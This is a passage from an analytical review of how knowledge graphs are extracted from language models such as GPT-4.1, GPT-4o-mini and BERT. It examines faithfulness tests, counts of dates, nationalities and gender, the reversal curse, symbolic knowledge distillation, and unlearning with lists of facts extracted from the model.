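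An extracted graph can also suggest inferences that the model does not make. Given (Lisa Simpson, sibling, Bart Simpson), a program can add the reverse triple. *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* (Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models connect facts in this way. When GPT-4 got at least one direction of a symmetric relation right, it got both right in 38% of cases. When it correctly gave both steps in a chain of classes, it also gave the conclusion in 29% of cases. These figures are probably too low, because the test compared each answer with one recorded entity, and a person can have several siblings. GPT-4 is an old model, but the spouse questions that Ghosh and colleagues put to GPT-4.1 revealed a similar weakness.

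### Where and how the fact is stored

Even if a triple reflects a stored fact, it does not show how the model stores it. Ushio and colleagues describe two possibilities. The model might have a general representation of a relation such as "born in" and apply it to different people. Or it might store each statement separately, so that "Dante was born in Florence" and "Mozart was born in Salzburg" share no representation of the relation. Either kind of model could correctly say where both men were born, and the extracted triples would be identical. The graph uses one label for both links because the experimenter or a merging program chose it, or because the model wrote the same words twice.

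Ushio and colleagues looked for representations of relations in RoBERTa's hidden states. They inserted a pair of words into a fixed sentence and combined the hidden states into one list of numbers for the pair. They then trained RoBERTa further so that pairs with similar relations, such as ("wing", "air") and ("flipper", "water"), would have similar lists.

The resulting model, RelBERT, correctly answered 73% of a set of analogy questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, about 20 percentage points more than GPT-3. It was trained only on relations between ordinary concepts, but it also recognized relations between named entities. Even when the researchers removed all training examples of a relation, such as the one between a thing and its category, the model could still represent that relation.

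They conclude that RoBERTa must have some explicit representation of at least the common relations between words, although they don't know how it encodes them. The results for relations left out of RelBERT's training support this, since it can't have learned them from examples. But the extra training changed RoBERTa's weights, so it may have created some of the structure that the test found. Zhong and colleagues raised a similar problem with trained prompts.

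Elazar and colleagues examined BERT's hidden states without such training. They filled in several patterns about capitals with different countries and plotted the hidden state at each blank. The points grouped mostly by sentence pattern and less by country, even though BERT answers questions about capitals very consistently. These hidden states don't show information organized by country, which a graph with one node per country might suggest. The relevant information may occupy only a small part of the hidden states, as it does for the probes that pick out answers a model never states.

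### Tests of faithfulness

If a graph is faithful to a model, it should predict answers that weren't used to build it. To test this, researchers could sample triples, write questions that depend on them, and record the answer each triple predicts before asking the model. The questions could use new wording, reverse the entities, ask for comparisons, or chain several facts together.

Most of a good model's answers are true, so a reader could also predict them from an encyclopedia. The informative cases are those where the graph and the encyclopedia differ, such as the William McKinley triple in the GPT-4.1 graph. That triple describes a stable feature of the model if McKinley also appears in GPT-4.1's answers to several new questions, but it records little more than one bad answer if those answers usually contain the right name.

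Such cases are rare in the best graphs, so researchers would need to find the false triples and then test them. They should also compare the graph with simpler predictors, such as the most common answer for each relation or a guess based on the name, as Lehmann and colleagues did when they compared stated numbers with shortcuts.

A second test is to change a fact in the model and extract the graph again. The 450°F cake model of Slocum and colleagues would suit this test. Researchers would request facts about cakes, cupcakes, bread and unrelated subjects such as Chile before and after the training, then sort the triples into the groups that Hase and colleagues used. The triple for the cake's temperature should change however the request is worded, and so should triples that follow from it. Triples about bread and Chile should stay the same.

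The researchers would need to repeat each request several times, because triples appear and disappear between runs even when the model hasn't changed. They would also need to check the model's behaviour outside the extraction. If the model now writes oven software for 450°F but the graph still contains 350°F, the extraction has missed a real change. If the graph contains 450°F but the software doesn't, the training may have changed only the answer to a direct question, and the triple would match that answer but not the rest of the model's behaviour.

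This test requires training the model further, which is straightforward for Llama or RoBERTa. When a developer doesn't allow it, outsiders can still test predictions or state the new fact in the prompt. But a fact in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so its appearance in the graph would only show that the model had used the prompt.

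## What comparisons and counts say about a model

Most researchers who use graphs to study models compare the graphs of several models or count what a whole graph contains, rather than testing individual triples. Either approach can work despite many false triples if the errors affect both sides of a comparison about equally. Otherwise, the result may reflect the extraction rather than the models.

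### RoBERTa early in training

To see what a model learns as it trains, Swamy and colleagues trained a small RoBERTa model from scratch on 15 GB of Wikipedia articles. They extracted graphs from it after one, three, five and seven epochs, or passes through the text, and from three finished models: BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. Each model filled the blanks in 305 of LAMA's question-answering sentences and up to 5,530 sentences about people's births and deaths. A parser then turned the completed sentences into triples.

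The researchers compared the graphs in three ways. Graph edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into another, where each change adds, removes or replaces a node or link. If one graph has (Dante, born in, Florence), the other has (Dante, born in, Rome) and they are otherwise identical, replacing one node is enough and the distance is 1. Finding the exact minimum is slow for large graphs, so they used an approximation. The second measure converts each graph into a list of 100 numbers and calculates the distance between the lists. The third compares how often each part of speech occurs in the model's graph and in a reference graph, made from the same sentences with the correct words filled in:

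overprediction = 100 × (count in model's graph − count in reference graph) / count in reference graph

For the birthplace sentences, they measured how far each graph was from that of the finished RoBERTa:

| Model | Graph edit distance | Distance between lists |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 1 epoch | 141.25 | 0.2260 |
| RoBERTa, 3 epochs | 135.00 | 0.1733 |
| RoBERTa, 5 epochs | 130.50 | 0.1607 |
| RoBERTa, 7 epochs | 121.50 | 0.1605 |
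| DistilBERT | 28.50 | 0.0284 |
| BERT | 16.50 | 0.0202 |

Both distances shrink with training, which Swamy and colleagues take as evidence that the model is acquiring knowledge. It probably is, but the table compares each graph with RoBERTa's rather than with the facts, so sharing RoBERTa's mistakes also reduces the distance. Between the fifth and seventh epochs, the edit distance has its largest drop while the other distance barely changes, so the two measures give different estimates of the pace of learning. Because the new model has six layers to the finished RoBERTa's twelve, more training might never close the whole gap.

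The ranking of the finished models is also uncertain. The researchers manually calculated a separate set of edit distances for the birthplace sentences, and in that set DistilBERT is closer to RoBERTa (272) than BERT is (287).

The part-of-speech results show the effects of early training most clearly. On the question-answering sentences, the graph had 77.9% too few nouns after one epoch and 40.5% too few after three. After one epoch, 23 of 40 newly predicted objects were function words such as "in" or "the", compared with 9 of 40 after three.

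This measure counts words without checking whether they are correct, so it is a poor basis for choosing further training data, which is how Swamy and colleagues propose to use it. If the model predicts "Sony" when the right answer is "Nintendo", the number of nouns is still right. On the birthplace sentences, the measure makes the model trained for one epoch look better than the finished RoBERTa, because the first model's graph had 0.5% too few nouns and the finished model's had 3.9% too many.

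### Size, pretraining and distillation

Hao and colleagues used BertNet to compare five finished models by the share of their triples that annotators accepted as true. The share was 0.63 for the smaller BERT and 0.70 for the larger, 0.70 for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.73 for the larger, and 0.67 for DistilBERT. They conclude that larger models encode better knowledge and that RoBERTa's improved pretraining helps. They also suggest that distillation, training one model to imitate another, may have removed "noisy information" from BERT.

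Their text mentions 12 relations, but the detailed results list 14. They also give the number of triples extracted per relation as both 100 and 1,000. This number matters less than how much the models' results vary between relations, which is the main source of uncertainty. The table below is calculated from the detailed results. The margin is for a 95% confidence interval and treats the 14 relations as a random sample of all the relations they might have chosen.

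| Comparison | Average difference, in percentage points | Margin | Relations higher / lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT over smaller BERT | +6.9 | ±4.4 | 13 / 1 |
| Larger RoBERTa over smaller RoBERTa | +2.9 | ±8.0 | 10 / 4 |
| Smaller RoBERTa over smaller BERT | +6.5 | ±8.6 | 10 / 4 |
| Larger RoBERTa over larger BERT | +2.4 | ±9.3 | 9 / 5 |
| DistilBERT over smaller BERT | +4.1 | ±6.3 | 7 / 6 |

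Only the larger BERT's advantage over the smaller one is clearly more than chance. The larger RoBERTa's lead over the larger BERT depends on a single relation, "featured thing", on which RoBERTa scored 0.89 and BERT 0.46. Without that relation, BERT would be slightly ahead. RoBERTa was also trained for longer and on more text than BERT, so even a reliable difference wouldn't show which change in pretraining was responsible.

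DistilBERT did better than the smaller BERT on seven relations and worse on six, with one tie. Hao and colleagues did not test whether distillation removes noise. DistilBERT may instead have kept the most common associations and lost many rarer ones, which could make its top-ranked triples more accurate while reducing the number of facts it encodes. Researchers could test the noise explanation by using DistilBERT to score true and false triples from BERT's graph. If distillation removes noise, the false triples should fall further in the ranking than the true ones.

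Accuracy among the top-ranked triples doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that encodes 200 potential risks and one that encodes 20,000 could both be 90% accurate on their 100 top-ranked triples. A better measure would extend each model's ranking until accuracy fell to some fixed level, such as 70%, and count the true triples up to that point. Even then, BertNet's two-token limit would exclude different entities from each graph, because BERT and RoBERTa split words into tokens differently.

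### Dates and nationalities

Counts over a whole graph can show patterns that no single triple shows. In the first GPTKB, the number of triples with the relation "year" rises steadily for more recent years, then drops from 549 for 2023 to 75 for 2024. Hu and colleagues point out that the drop matches the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4o-mini, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing.

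A fall in the number of triples per year is only a rough guide to a model's training cutoff, because people keep writing about a year long after it ends. *Mining the Mind*, a 2025 analysis of GPT-4.1 by Ghosh and colleagues, found 2.7 million triples with usable dates. The yearly count peaks at 2020, although OpenAI gives the model's cutoff as June 2024.

Deaths are more informative because, unlike elections or Olympic Games, they are rarely known in advance. The graph has 232 triples with a death date in 2024, and the monthly numbers fall below 20 from June onwards. The sample is small, but the result agrees with OpenAI's stated date, an independent check that few other counts have.

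The years 1753 and 1758 stand out from the rest of the eighteenth century, with 2,934 and 4,233 triples. Most of these triples give the year someone first described a species. The biologist Carl Linnaeus published his catalogue of plants in 1753 and the key edition of his catalogue of animals in 1758. GPT-4.1 has evidently learned that these years matter, but it may not have stored a date for each species, since it could produce "1758" for any animal that sounds like one Linnaeus named.

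The first GPTKB has 119,000 triples that give a nationality as American, 35,000 as British, 7,000 as Indian and 3,000 as Chinese. Hu and colleagues attribute this skew to mostly English training text, and note that Wikidata is less skewed. The GPT-4.1 graph has a similar pattern. Americans make up 31.5% of its nationality values but 4.3% of the world's population, while Indians make up 3.6% of the values and 18.2% of the population. Population is a poor baseline for a graph that includes many historical figures, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge.

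The crawls could also produce some of this skew, because they all used English prompts and the Babylon graphs differed greatly between languages. Repeating a crawl with Hindi or Chinese prompts would show how much of the skew remains.

The same concern applies to Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that much of GPT-4.1's non-English knowledge forms separate clusters. They followed paths that lead from an English entity to a non-English one, and only 22.6% returned to an English-language statement. But this graph identifies entities by name, so "Munich" and "München" are different nodes, and GPT-4.1 may connect the two even when the graph does not.

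### Missing inverses and the reversal curse

Marriage is symmetric, so every spouse triple should have a counterpart with the two names swapped. In the first GPTKB, only 8,000 of 318,000 spouse triples have one, and 6,000 of the 61,000 triples that name a parent company have a matching subsidiary triple. In the GPT-4.1 graph, 16% of spouse triples and 23% of sibling triples have counterparts.

Hu and colleagues connect these gaps to a weakness described in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). A generative model that learns "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the name and description in the same order. On questions that followed the training order, the largest model's accuracy was 96.7%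 for facts with the description first and 50.0% for facts with the name first. On questions that reversed the order, its accuracy was 0.1% and 0.0%, and the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real facts. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. For example, it answered that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Pfeiffer's son. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they don't know what GPT-4's training text contained.

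The reversal curse should leave gaps in a graph, but the crawl should also leave some. A well-known person's spouse may be obscure, and GPTKB's prompt encourages short or empty lists for obscure people. The crawl may also record the spouse as plain text and never ask about them, or it may use a different version of the original person's name.

In the spouse test that Ghosh and colleagues ran on GPT-4.1, direct questions recovered only 9% of the missing counterparts. The model gave no name in 13% of cases and a wrong one in the rest. This suggests better questioning would recover few of the missing triples. But some of the original triples were probably false, so a correct answer would count as a failure. Others may involve people who share a name or who married more than once. A more reliable test would use only confirmed marriages and include a short description of each person.

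Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model "cannot judge relation symmetry", which is more than their test shows. Berglund and colleagues found that models can reverse a fact when the prompt states it. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) uses a controlled training experiment to trace reversal failures to word order in the training text, and rules out a failure to understand inverse relations. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in both directions.

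Reasoning before answering also helps with real facts. Calderon and colleagues found that it reduced GPT-5's gap between the two directions from nine percentage points to two. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes one way this can work, in which the model proposes candidate names and checks each against the facts it can recall about that person. However, strict reversals remained difficult in that study, where the training text offered no intermediate steps. A crawl that allows more reasoning might therefore produce more matching pairs from the same model weights.

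Automatically adding the missing reverse of each fact would make a graph more useful as a database but could misrepresent the model. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined models that had learned to answer in both directions. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse were still far apart, which suggests that the models stored them as separate entries.

### Counting women and men

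Gender shows most clearly how a count can mislead:

| Graph | Source of the facts | Female | Male | Female values per male value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 15,000 | 8,000 | 1.9 |
| v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 196,000 | 168,000 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 34,000 | 70,000 | 0.5 |

The first GPTKB has nearly twice as many female values as male ones. But when Hu and colleagues classified first names with a software library, 47% were male and 37% female. The two results are compatible because the graph states a gender for only a small share of people. The ratio of gender values is the product of two other ratios:

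female values / male values = (women / men) × (share of women with a stated gender / share of men with a stated gender)

If first names are a fair guide to gender, the graph has 0.79 women per man. Yet it has 1.9 female gender values per male value, so GPT-4o-mini must state a woman's gender about 2.4 times as often as a man's.

Hu and colleagues think the graph probably reflects OpenAI's efforts to reduce gender bias. But writers often mention that someone is a woman when this is unusual for her role, as with the first woman in a profession, and a model could learn that habit without any such effort. The first names are better evidence for Hu and colleagues' explanation, since they give a ratio of 0.79 women per man, while Wikidata has about 0.2. But the higher figure could partly come from fictional characters or people GPT-4o-mini made up.

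The same problem affects the GPT-4.1 graph, which also omits most people's gender. Ghosh and colleagues observe that the graph tends to include gender when it is relevant to why the person is notable, yet they also treat the surplus of female values as a sign of "active gender debiasing". If gender is more often relevant for women, this tendency would produce a surplus without any debiasing. ChatGPT's answer that it knows more males than females may therefore have been right.

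The ratios for individual classes support this caution. The labels "person" and "human" mean the same thing, but entities of the class "person" have 1.31 female values per male value, while those of the class "human" have 0.88. Among politicians, the ratio is 3.12. Most politicians have been men, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 states a politician's gender more often when she is a woman. For actors, the ratio is 0.03, largely because the graph lists women separately as actresses.

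Ghosh and colleagues also suggest that the debiasing is selective, because English-speaking countries account for 43% of the nationalities with more female than male values. That figure would support their claim only if English-speaking countries made up a much smaller share of the 50 nationalities they examined.

In GPTKB 2.0, male values for gender outnumber female ones by two to one. Besides switching to GPT-5.1, Hu and colleagues gave the model descriptions of the entities, merged duplicates and stopped the crawl at a smaller size. Any of these changes could affect which people the graph includes or how often it states their gender, so the ratio doesn't show that OpenAI abandoned debiasing for GPT-5.1.

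Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by sampling people from each graph, establishing their genders from other sources, and calculating the two ratios in the formula separately. They could then give all three models the same names and prompt. If the models still differed in how often they stated women's and men's genders, the difference would come from the models rather than the crawls.

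### Other patterns in the GPT-4.1 graph

Dividing by the right total can make an apparent bias disappear. The GPT-4.1 graph has 11,781 triples recording membership of the US Democratic Party and 9,452 for the Republican Party. Ghosh and colleagues counted favourable triples, such as awards, and unfavourable ones, such as convictions. Democrats had 0.359 favourable triples per member and Republicans 0.361. The unfavourable rates were 0.0042 and 0.0056, or only about 50 triples for each party if each membership triple represents one politician. This is reasonable evidence against a large difference in recorded awards and convictions, but it doesn't show how GPT-4.1 describes politicians in ordinary prose.

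Sometimes the extraction rules determine the result. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 60.0% belonged to the humanities, 23.8% to the arts and 0.2% to science. The crawl queries the model only about named entities, so it can query it about Marie Curie but not about radioactivity. The percentages therefore reflect what kinds of things have proper names at least as much as what GPT-4.1 knows, though Ghosh and colleagues see a "critical knowledge gap" in the model.

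Ghosh and colleagues also found almost no private contact details, with phone numbers for two subjects and an email address for one. But the prompt asked for general facts, and a model might release private information only in response to a targeted request. They acknowledge that their analysis does not formally guarantee privacy.

Finally, they contrast the graph's 75% accuracy with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and conclude that benchmarks overstate the model's factual accuracy. MMLU is multiple-choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer, whereas in the crawl it has to choose which facts to state and produce each one. The two percentages measure different tasks, so the 75% is not a correction of the 90.2%.

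### How many weights per fact

The estimate of 79 weights per triple for GPT-4o-mini becomes far less precise if the model's size and the share of true triples can vary. If the model has 4 to 20 billion weights and 31% to 92% of the triples are true, it has between 43 and 639 weights per true triple.

The total number of triples extracted from each model cannot be used to test whether knowledge grows with model size. When Hu and colleagues estimated the cost of crawling GPT-4o, they assumed that it had 25 times as many weights as GPT-4o-mini and that knowledge grows roughly in proportion. Those assumptions imply about 2.5 billion triples for GPT-4o. But the crawl of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, produced about as many triples as the crawl of GPT-4o-mini, and the crawl of GPT-5.1 produced fewer than half as many.

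A sound estimate of storage capacity requires a model of known size and a list of facts known to be in its training text. Researchers could then ask the model about each fact directly and count how many it had retained. Experiments with synthetic training text meet both conditions, but the experiment behind the theoretical figure of four weights per triple covered only six facts per entity.

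## Using the extracted graph in other tasks

A downstream test uses a graph for another task, such as training another model or answering questions, and measures performance on that task. A good result shows that the graph is useful, but not that it is faithful to the model it came from. For example, correcting the cake model's 450°F triple to 350°F would improve a recipe app built on the graph but make the graph less faithful. Downstream success is evidence of faithfulness only when the task depends on what the model encodes or does, and most tasks depend on what is true of the world.

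Few projects have tested an extracted graph in a downstream task. In their BertNet paper, Hao and colleagues mention decision making and machine learning as uses for knowledge graphs, but they include no downstream task in the main text or appendices. Parović, Li and Du (2025), in *Generating Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs from Large Language Models*, built graphs about books and landmarks and concluded that growing numbers of errors could limit the practical value of large graphs. They measured overlap with Wikidata but did not try the graphs in an application. Overlap also understates quality, since 103 of the 180 relations about books that they checked were correct despite having no match in Wikidata.

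### Training a smaller model on GPT-3's triples

West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) ran the main historical test in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*. They had GPT-3 write triples about everyday events, then trained a much smaller model on them. A typical triple is (X starts running, effect on X, gets in shape). The triples use seven relations, such as what X wants after an event, what X needed beforehand and what could prevent the event. These relations come from ATOMIC 2020, a graph written by people, which has about 609,000 triples for them.

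The work had four steps:

1. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, saw ten sample events at a time and wrote new ones, 165,000 in all.
2. Curie, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-3, completed each event ten times for each relation. Removing duplicates and unusable text left 6.46 million triples.
3. People judged 10,000 of these triples. West and colleagues used 8,000 of the judgements to train a RoBERTa model as a "critic", which predicts whether a person would accept a triple.
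4. GPT-2 XL, an older model with about 1.5 billion weights, learned from the triples. This model is called the student, and GPT-3 the teacher.

Generating the triples cost about $6,000, compared with an estimated $40,000 for the human-written ones. West and colleagues tested the student models on 1,000 pairs, each made of a relation and an event held out from the human-written graph, and had people judge the answers.

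| Triples used for training | Number | Triples accepted | Student's answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.1% |
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3, lenient filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

GPT-3 itself scored 73.3% on the same test. Training on even the unfiltered triples raised GPT-2 XL's score by 33 percentage points. Strict filtering added another nine points, although it left fewer than half as many triples.

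The critic rejected contradictions, such as X being unable to find a shirt and therefore wearing it, and events that made no sense by themselves. But roughly two thirds of the triples it removed were ones that people would have accepted. Strict filtering reduced the number of acceptable triples from about 5.1 million to about 2.4 million. The student still improved despite this loss, but the loss makes the filtered graph a poor record of GPT-3.

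### What the student's score says about GPT-3

In ordinary distillation, a student learns to give the same probabilities as its teacher. If T(y) is the probability that the teacher produces a text y, and S(y) is the student's probability for the same text, training tries to minimize the cross-entropy:

H(T, S) = −Σ T(y) log S(y), summed over all possible texts y

This sum is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. It has a term for every possible text, which is too many to add up, so West and colleagues approximated it by training the student on samples from GPT-3. With enough samples, a perfect student would copy GPT-3 on this task, including its mistakes.

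The critic changes the target distribution that the student learns to copy. If A(y) is 1 for texts that the critic accepts and 0 for the rest, the new target is proportional to T(y) × A(y). Suppose that, for someone who goes to bed, GPT-3 generates "falls asleep" in 60% of samples, "turns off the light" in 20% and nonsense in 20%. If the critic rejects only the nonsense, the target becomes 75% "falls asleep" and 25% "turns off the light". A student that learns this target gives better answers than GPT-3 because it leaves out the nonsense, which also makes it a less faithful copy of GPT-3.

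An exact copy of GPT-3 would have scored about 73.3%, so the best student's lead of 14 percentage points must come from differences between the two models. That lead can't be evidence that the filtered graph is faithful to GPT-3.

Even the student trained on unfiltered triples scored five points higher than GPT-3. West and colleagues suggest that some of GPT-3's mistakes may have disappeared in training, or that the student benefited from specializing in one kind of commonsense. An earlier result supports the second explanation. In *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (2020), a model with about 400 times fewer weights than GPT-3 also beat it after training on the human-written graph. That model had not trained on GPT-3's triples, so a model can outperform GPT-3 on this kind of task without learning anything from it.

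The comparison also favours the student. West and colleagues describe it as 100 times smaller than its teacher, which is true relative to the largest GPT-3 model. But they generated GPT-3's test answers by the same method as the triples, so the answers apparently came from Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model. They also left out GPT-3 combined with the critic, because the critic might reject every answer to a question. They could have avoided this by having GPT-3 write ten answers to each question and keeping the one the critic scored highest. This would have shown how much of the best student's lead was due to the critic alone.

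A useful set of triples may also reveal little about how one model differs from another. When West and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with GPT-J and T5-11B, people accepted about 72% of the triples from each. *NovaCOMET*, a later paper by West, Bras and colleagues, extends the approach to freely worded relations and reports better commonsense reasoning than general models such as Flan-T5. This is further evidence that extracted triples make good training material, but the reasoning scores measure the model trained on the triples, not the models that supplied them.

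### Querying GPTKB 2.0

The GPTKB 2.0 website lets people query the graph directly in SPARQL, a language for searching graphs. They can run lookups such as (?, member of, Eurozone) and count or sort the results. Hu and colleagues point out that one query can replace thousands of prompts to a model.

One sample query lists the entities with the most names. The United States comes first with 128, the Academy Award for Best Cinematography has 109, and "Minister of Defence" has 77. Many countries have a minister of defence, so some of those 77 names may belong to different posts that the program merged by mistake. SPARQL makes it easy to find such suspicious cases among 1.6 million entities.

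For people who do not know SPARQL, the website includes GRASP, an agent that turns English questions into queries. When asked what Budapest is known for, it finds the entity for Budapest and the relation "notableFor", writes a query and returns a list. Users can inspect each step and edit the query, which is useful when an answer is wrong or incomplete. GPT-5.1 may have generated a false triple, the crawl may have missed the fact, or GRASP may have chosen the wrong relation. The graph has 208,000 relations, so some triples about what Budapest is known for could easily use a relation other than "notableFor".

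The website also offers entity linking, which connects names in a user's text to entries in the graph. The linking program, LELA, looks up entities that share a name and uses the surrounding text to select one, or returns no match if none fits. In Hu and colleagues' example, a text mentions Mercury once as a planet and once as a Roman god. LELA links both mentions correctly, even though the name refers to the planet in 53 recorded cases and to the god in 16.

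These are working demonstrations, and Hu and colleagues do not report how often GRASP answers correctly or how often LELA picks the right entity. The paper's accuracy figures cover the triples and the merging of names during the crawl, but not performance on users' questions or texts, where a program has to interpret unfamiliar wording.

Neither GPTKB 2.0 paper compares answers from the graph with answers from GPT-5.1 in its main text, and the BertNet paper has no such comparison for its models. Ghosh and colleagues came closest when they asked GPT-4.1 about missing spouse triples, but their test covered one relation and only facts that the graph lacked. Hu and colleagues describe GPTKB 2.0 as an approximation of the model's factual beliefs, and a comparison of answers would help show how close the approximation is.

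Such a comparison would have to match individual answers, because the graph and the model can have the same total score and still answer many questions differently. Suppose each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. They could give the same answer to every question, including the 20 they get wrong, or they could get different questions wrong and disagree on 40. This difference should matter to anyone who reads the graph in place of the model, though it might not matter to someone who only wants correct answers.

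### Choosing facts for a model to forget

Unlearning does depend on what the model encodes. It means training a model to lose specified knowledge, for example because someone wants their personal details removed. The person can list the details, but can't see which of them the model has learned. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested what happens when the list doesn't match what the model has learned, and whether facts extracted from the model make a better list.

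They used fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark so they could control exactly what the model learned. For each of 20 authors, they split 15 question-answer pairs into three groups of five. They taught Llama 2 7B the answers in two of the groups, along with facts about 180 other authors. They then used gradient ascent to make the answers on a removal list less likely. The table shows the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers after 60 training steps. All of these probabilities were above 0.99 at the start.

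| Facts | List has only learned facts | List also has facts never learned |
|---|---|---|
| Learned and on the list | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Learned but missing from the list | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| About other authors | 0.66 | 0.41 |

When the list was incomplete, the model's recall of the missing facts declined only about as much as its recall of facts about unrelated authors, so removing some facts about a person did little to remove the rest. Expanding the list with facts the model had never learned barely helped remove the intended ones but did much more damage to everything else.

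Kim and colleagues explain the damage using gradients, which show how changes to the weights affect the model's errors. For a small training step of size η, the increase in error on other facts is approximately:

increase ≈ η × ⟨g(list), g(other)⟩

The inner product in the brackets is large when the changes that disrupt the listed facts also disrupt the other facts. It was much larger for facts the model had never learned than for facts it had learned. The proposed explanation is that training against a fact the model never learned has no specific memory to target, so the training disturbs weights the model uses for other things.

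### Extracting the removal list from the model

Their method for making a better list, CONFS, resembles a small crawl around one person. It prompts the model five times to list every fact it can about the person, giving only the name. GPT-4o turns the replies into triples and splits any that contain several facts. CONFS then prompts the model for further details, such as the publication year of a book it has named, and GPT-4o writes a question for each fact. Finally, the model answers every question five times, and CONFS drops facts that these answers tend to contradict.

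This last check tests whether the model repeats a statement, whereas the critic that West and colleagues used tests whether people would accept it. Kim and colleagues deliberately keep false statements that the model gives consistently, because it would go on producing them for users. Filtering for truth would make this list worse by removing those statements.

The researchers knew which facts about the 20 authors the model had been trained on, so they could measure how well each method recovered those facts.

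| Method | Questions | Share of training facts recovered | Share of questions matching a training fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall of questions and answers | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| Method from RWKU, an earlier unlearning test | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| CONFS without the consistency check | 757 | 37.5% | 22.7% |
| CONFS | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

The check removed more than half of the questions, apparently without losing any training facts, so consistency was a good sign that a fact came from the training on these authors. Still, more than half of the remaining questions matched nothing in that training. Some may reflect claims the model consistently makes up, which belong on the list by Kim and colleagues' definition. The 37.8% is probably too low, because a training answer that combines several facts counts as recovered only if a single question covers all of them. In more than half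 of the misses, the list contained at least part of the answer.

They then used each list for unlearning with several training methods. The next table shows how much of the correct answers' wording the model still reproduced, first for the 20 authors it was supposed to forget and then for the other authors. Gradient difference adds training that preserves other facts, and negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler alternative to gradient ascent.

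| Removal list | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training facts | 54% / 57% | 52% / 66% | 52% / 54% |
| Free recall | 84% / 78% | 86% / 88% | 63% / 46% |
| RWKU method | 59% / 38% | 58% / 60% | 61% / 61% |
| CONFS without the check | 45% / 73% | 57% / 80% | 50% / 56% |
| CONFS | 37% / 85% | 50% / 83% | 49% / 62% |

Before unlearning, both figures were 98%. CONFS best separated the two groups of authors with all three methods. The consistency check also made the model forget more about the intended authors and less about the others each time. This is better evidence for the extracted facts than a high accuracy score would be, because lists that don't match the model do worse on this task.

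However, a close match can't be the whole explanation. The original training facts necessarily match what the model was taught, yet they did worse than CONFS on both measures with all three methods. Using them for gradient ascent damaged knowledge of the other authors almost as much as knowledge of the intended ones. CONFS also has fewer questions, each about a single fact, and either difference could make unlearning less destructive. To separate these effects, researchers could rewrite the original facts as single-fact questions and use the same number of questions for both lists.

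A fourth method, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know, shows why both groups of authors matter. With every list, the model reproduced almost none of the correct wording for either the intended authors or the others, because it had learned to refuse nearly everything.

The advantage was also smaller for real people. Kim and colleagues compared CONFS with the list supplied by RWKU on ten public figures. Gradient ascent lowered the model's score on direct questions about these people from 0.521 to 0.060 with CONFS and to 0.065 with the RWKU list, a negligible difference. When they trained the model to say that it doesn't know, CONFS reduced the score to 0.368, while the RWKU list left it at 0.525. But CONFS also lowered the score on related facts that the model was supposed to keep, from 0.523 to 0.488. Public figures are an easy case for extraction because the training data usually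 contains a lot about them. The people most likely to request removal may be much more obscure, and for obscure subjects a model often fails to state facts that it encodes. Those facts would be missing from the removal list, and the experiment with invented authors suggests that most of them would survive the unlearning.
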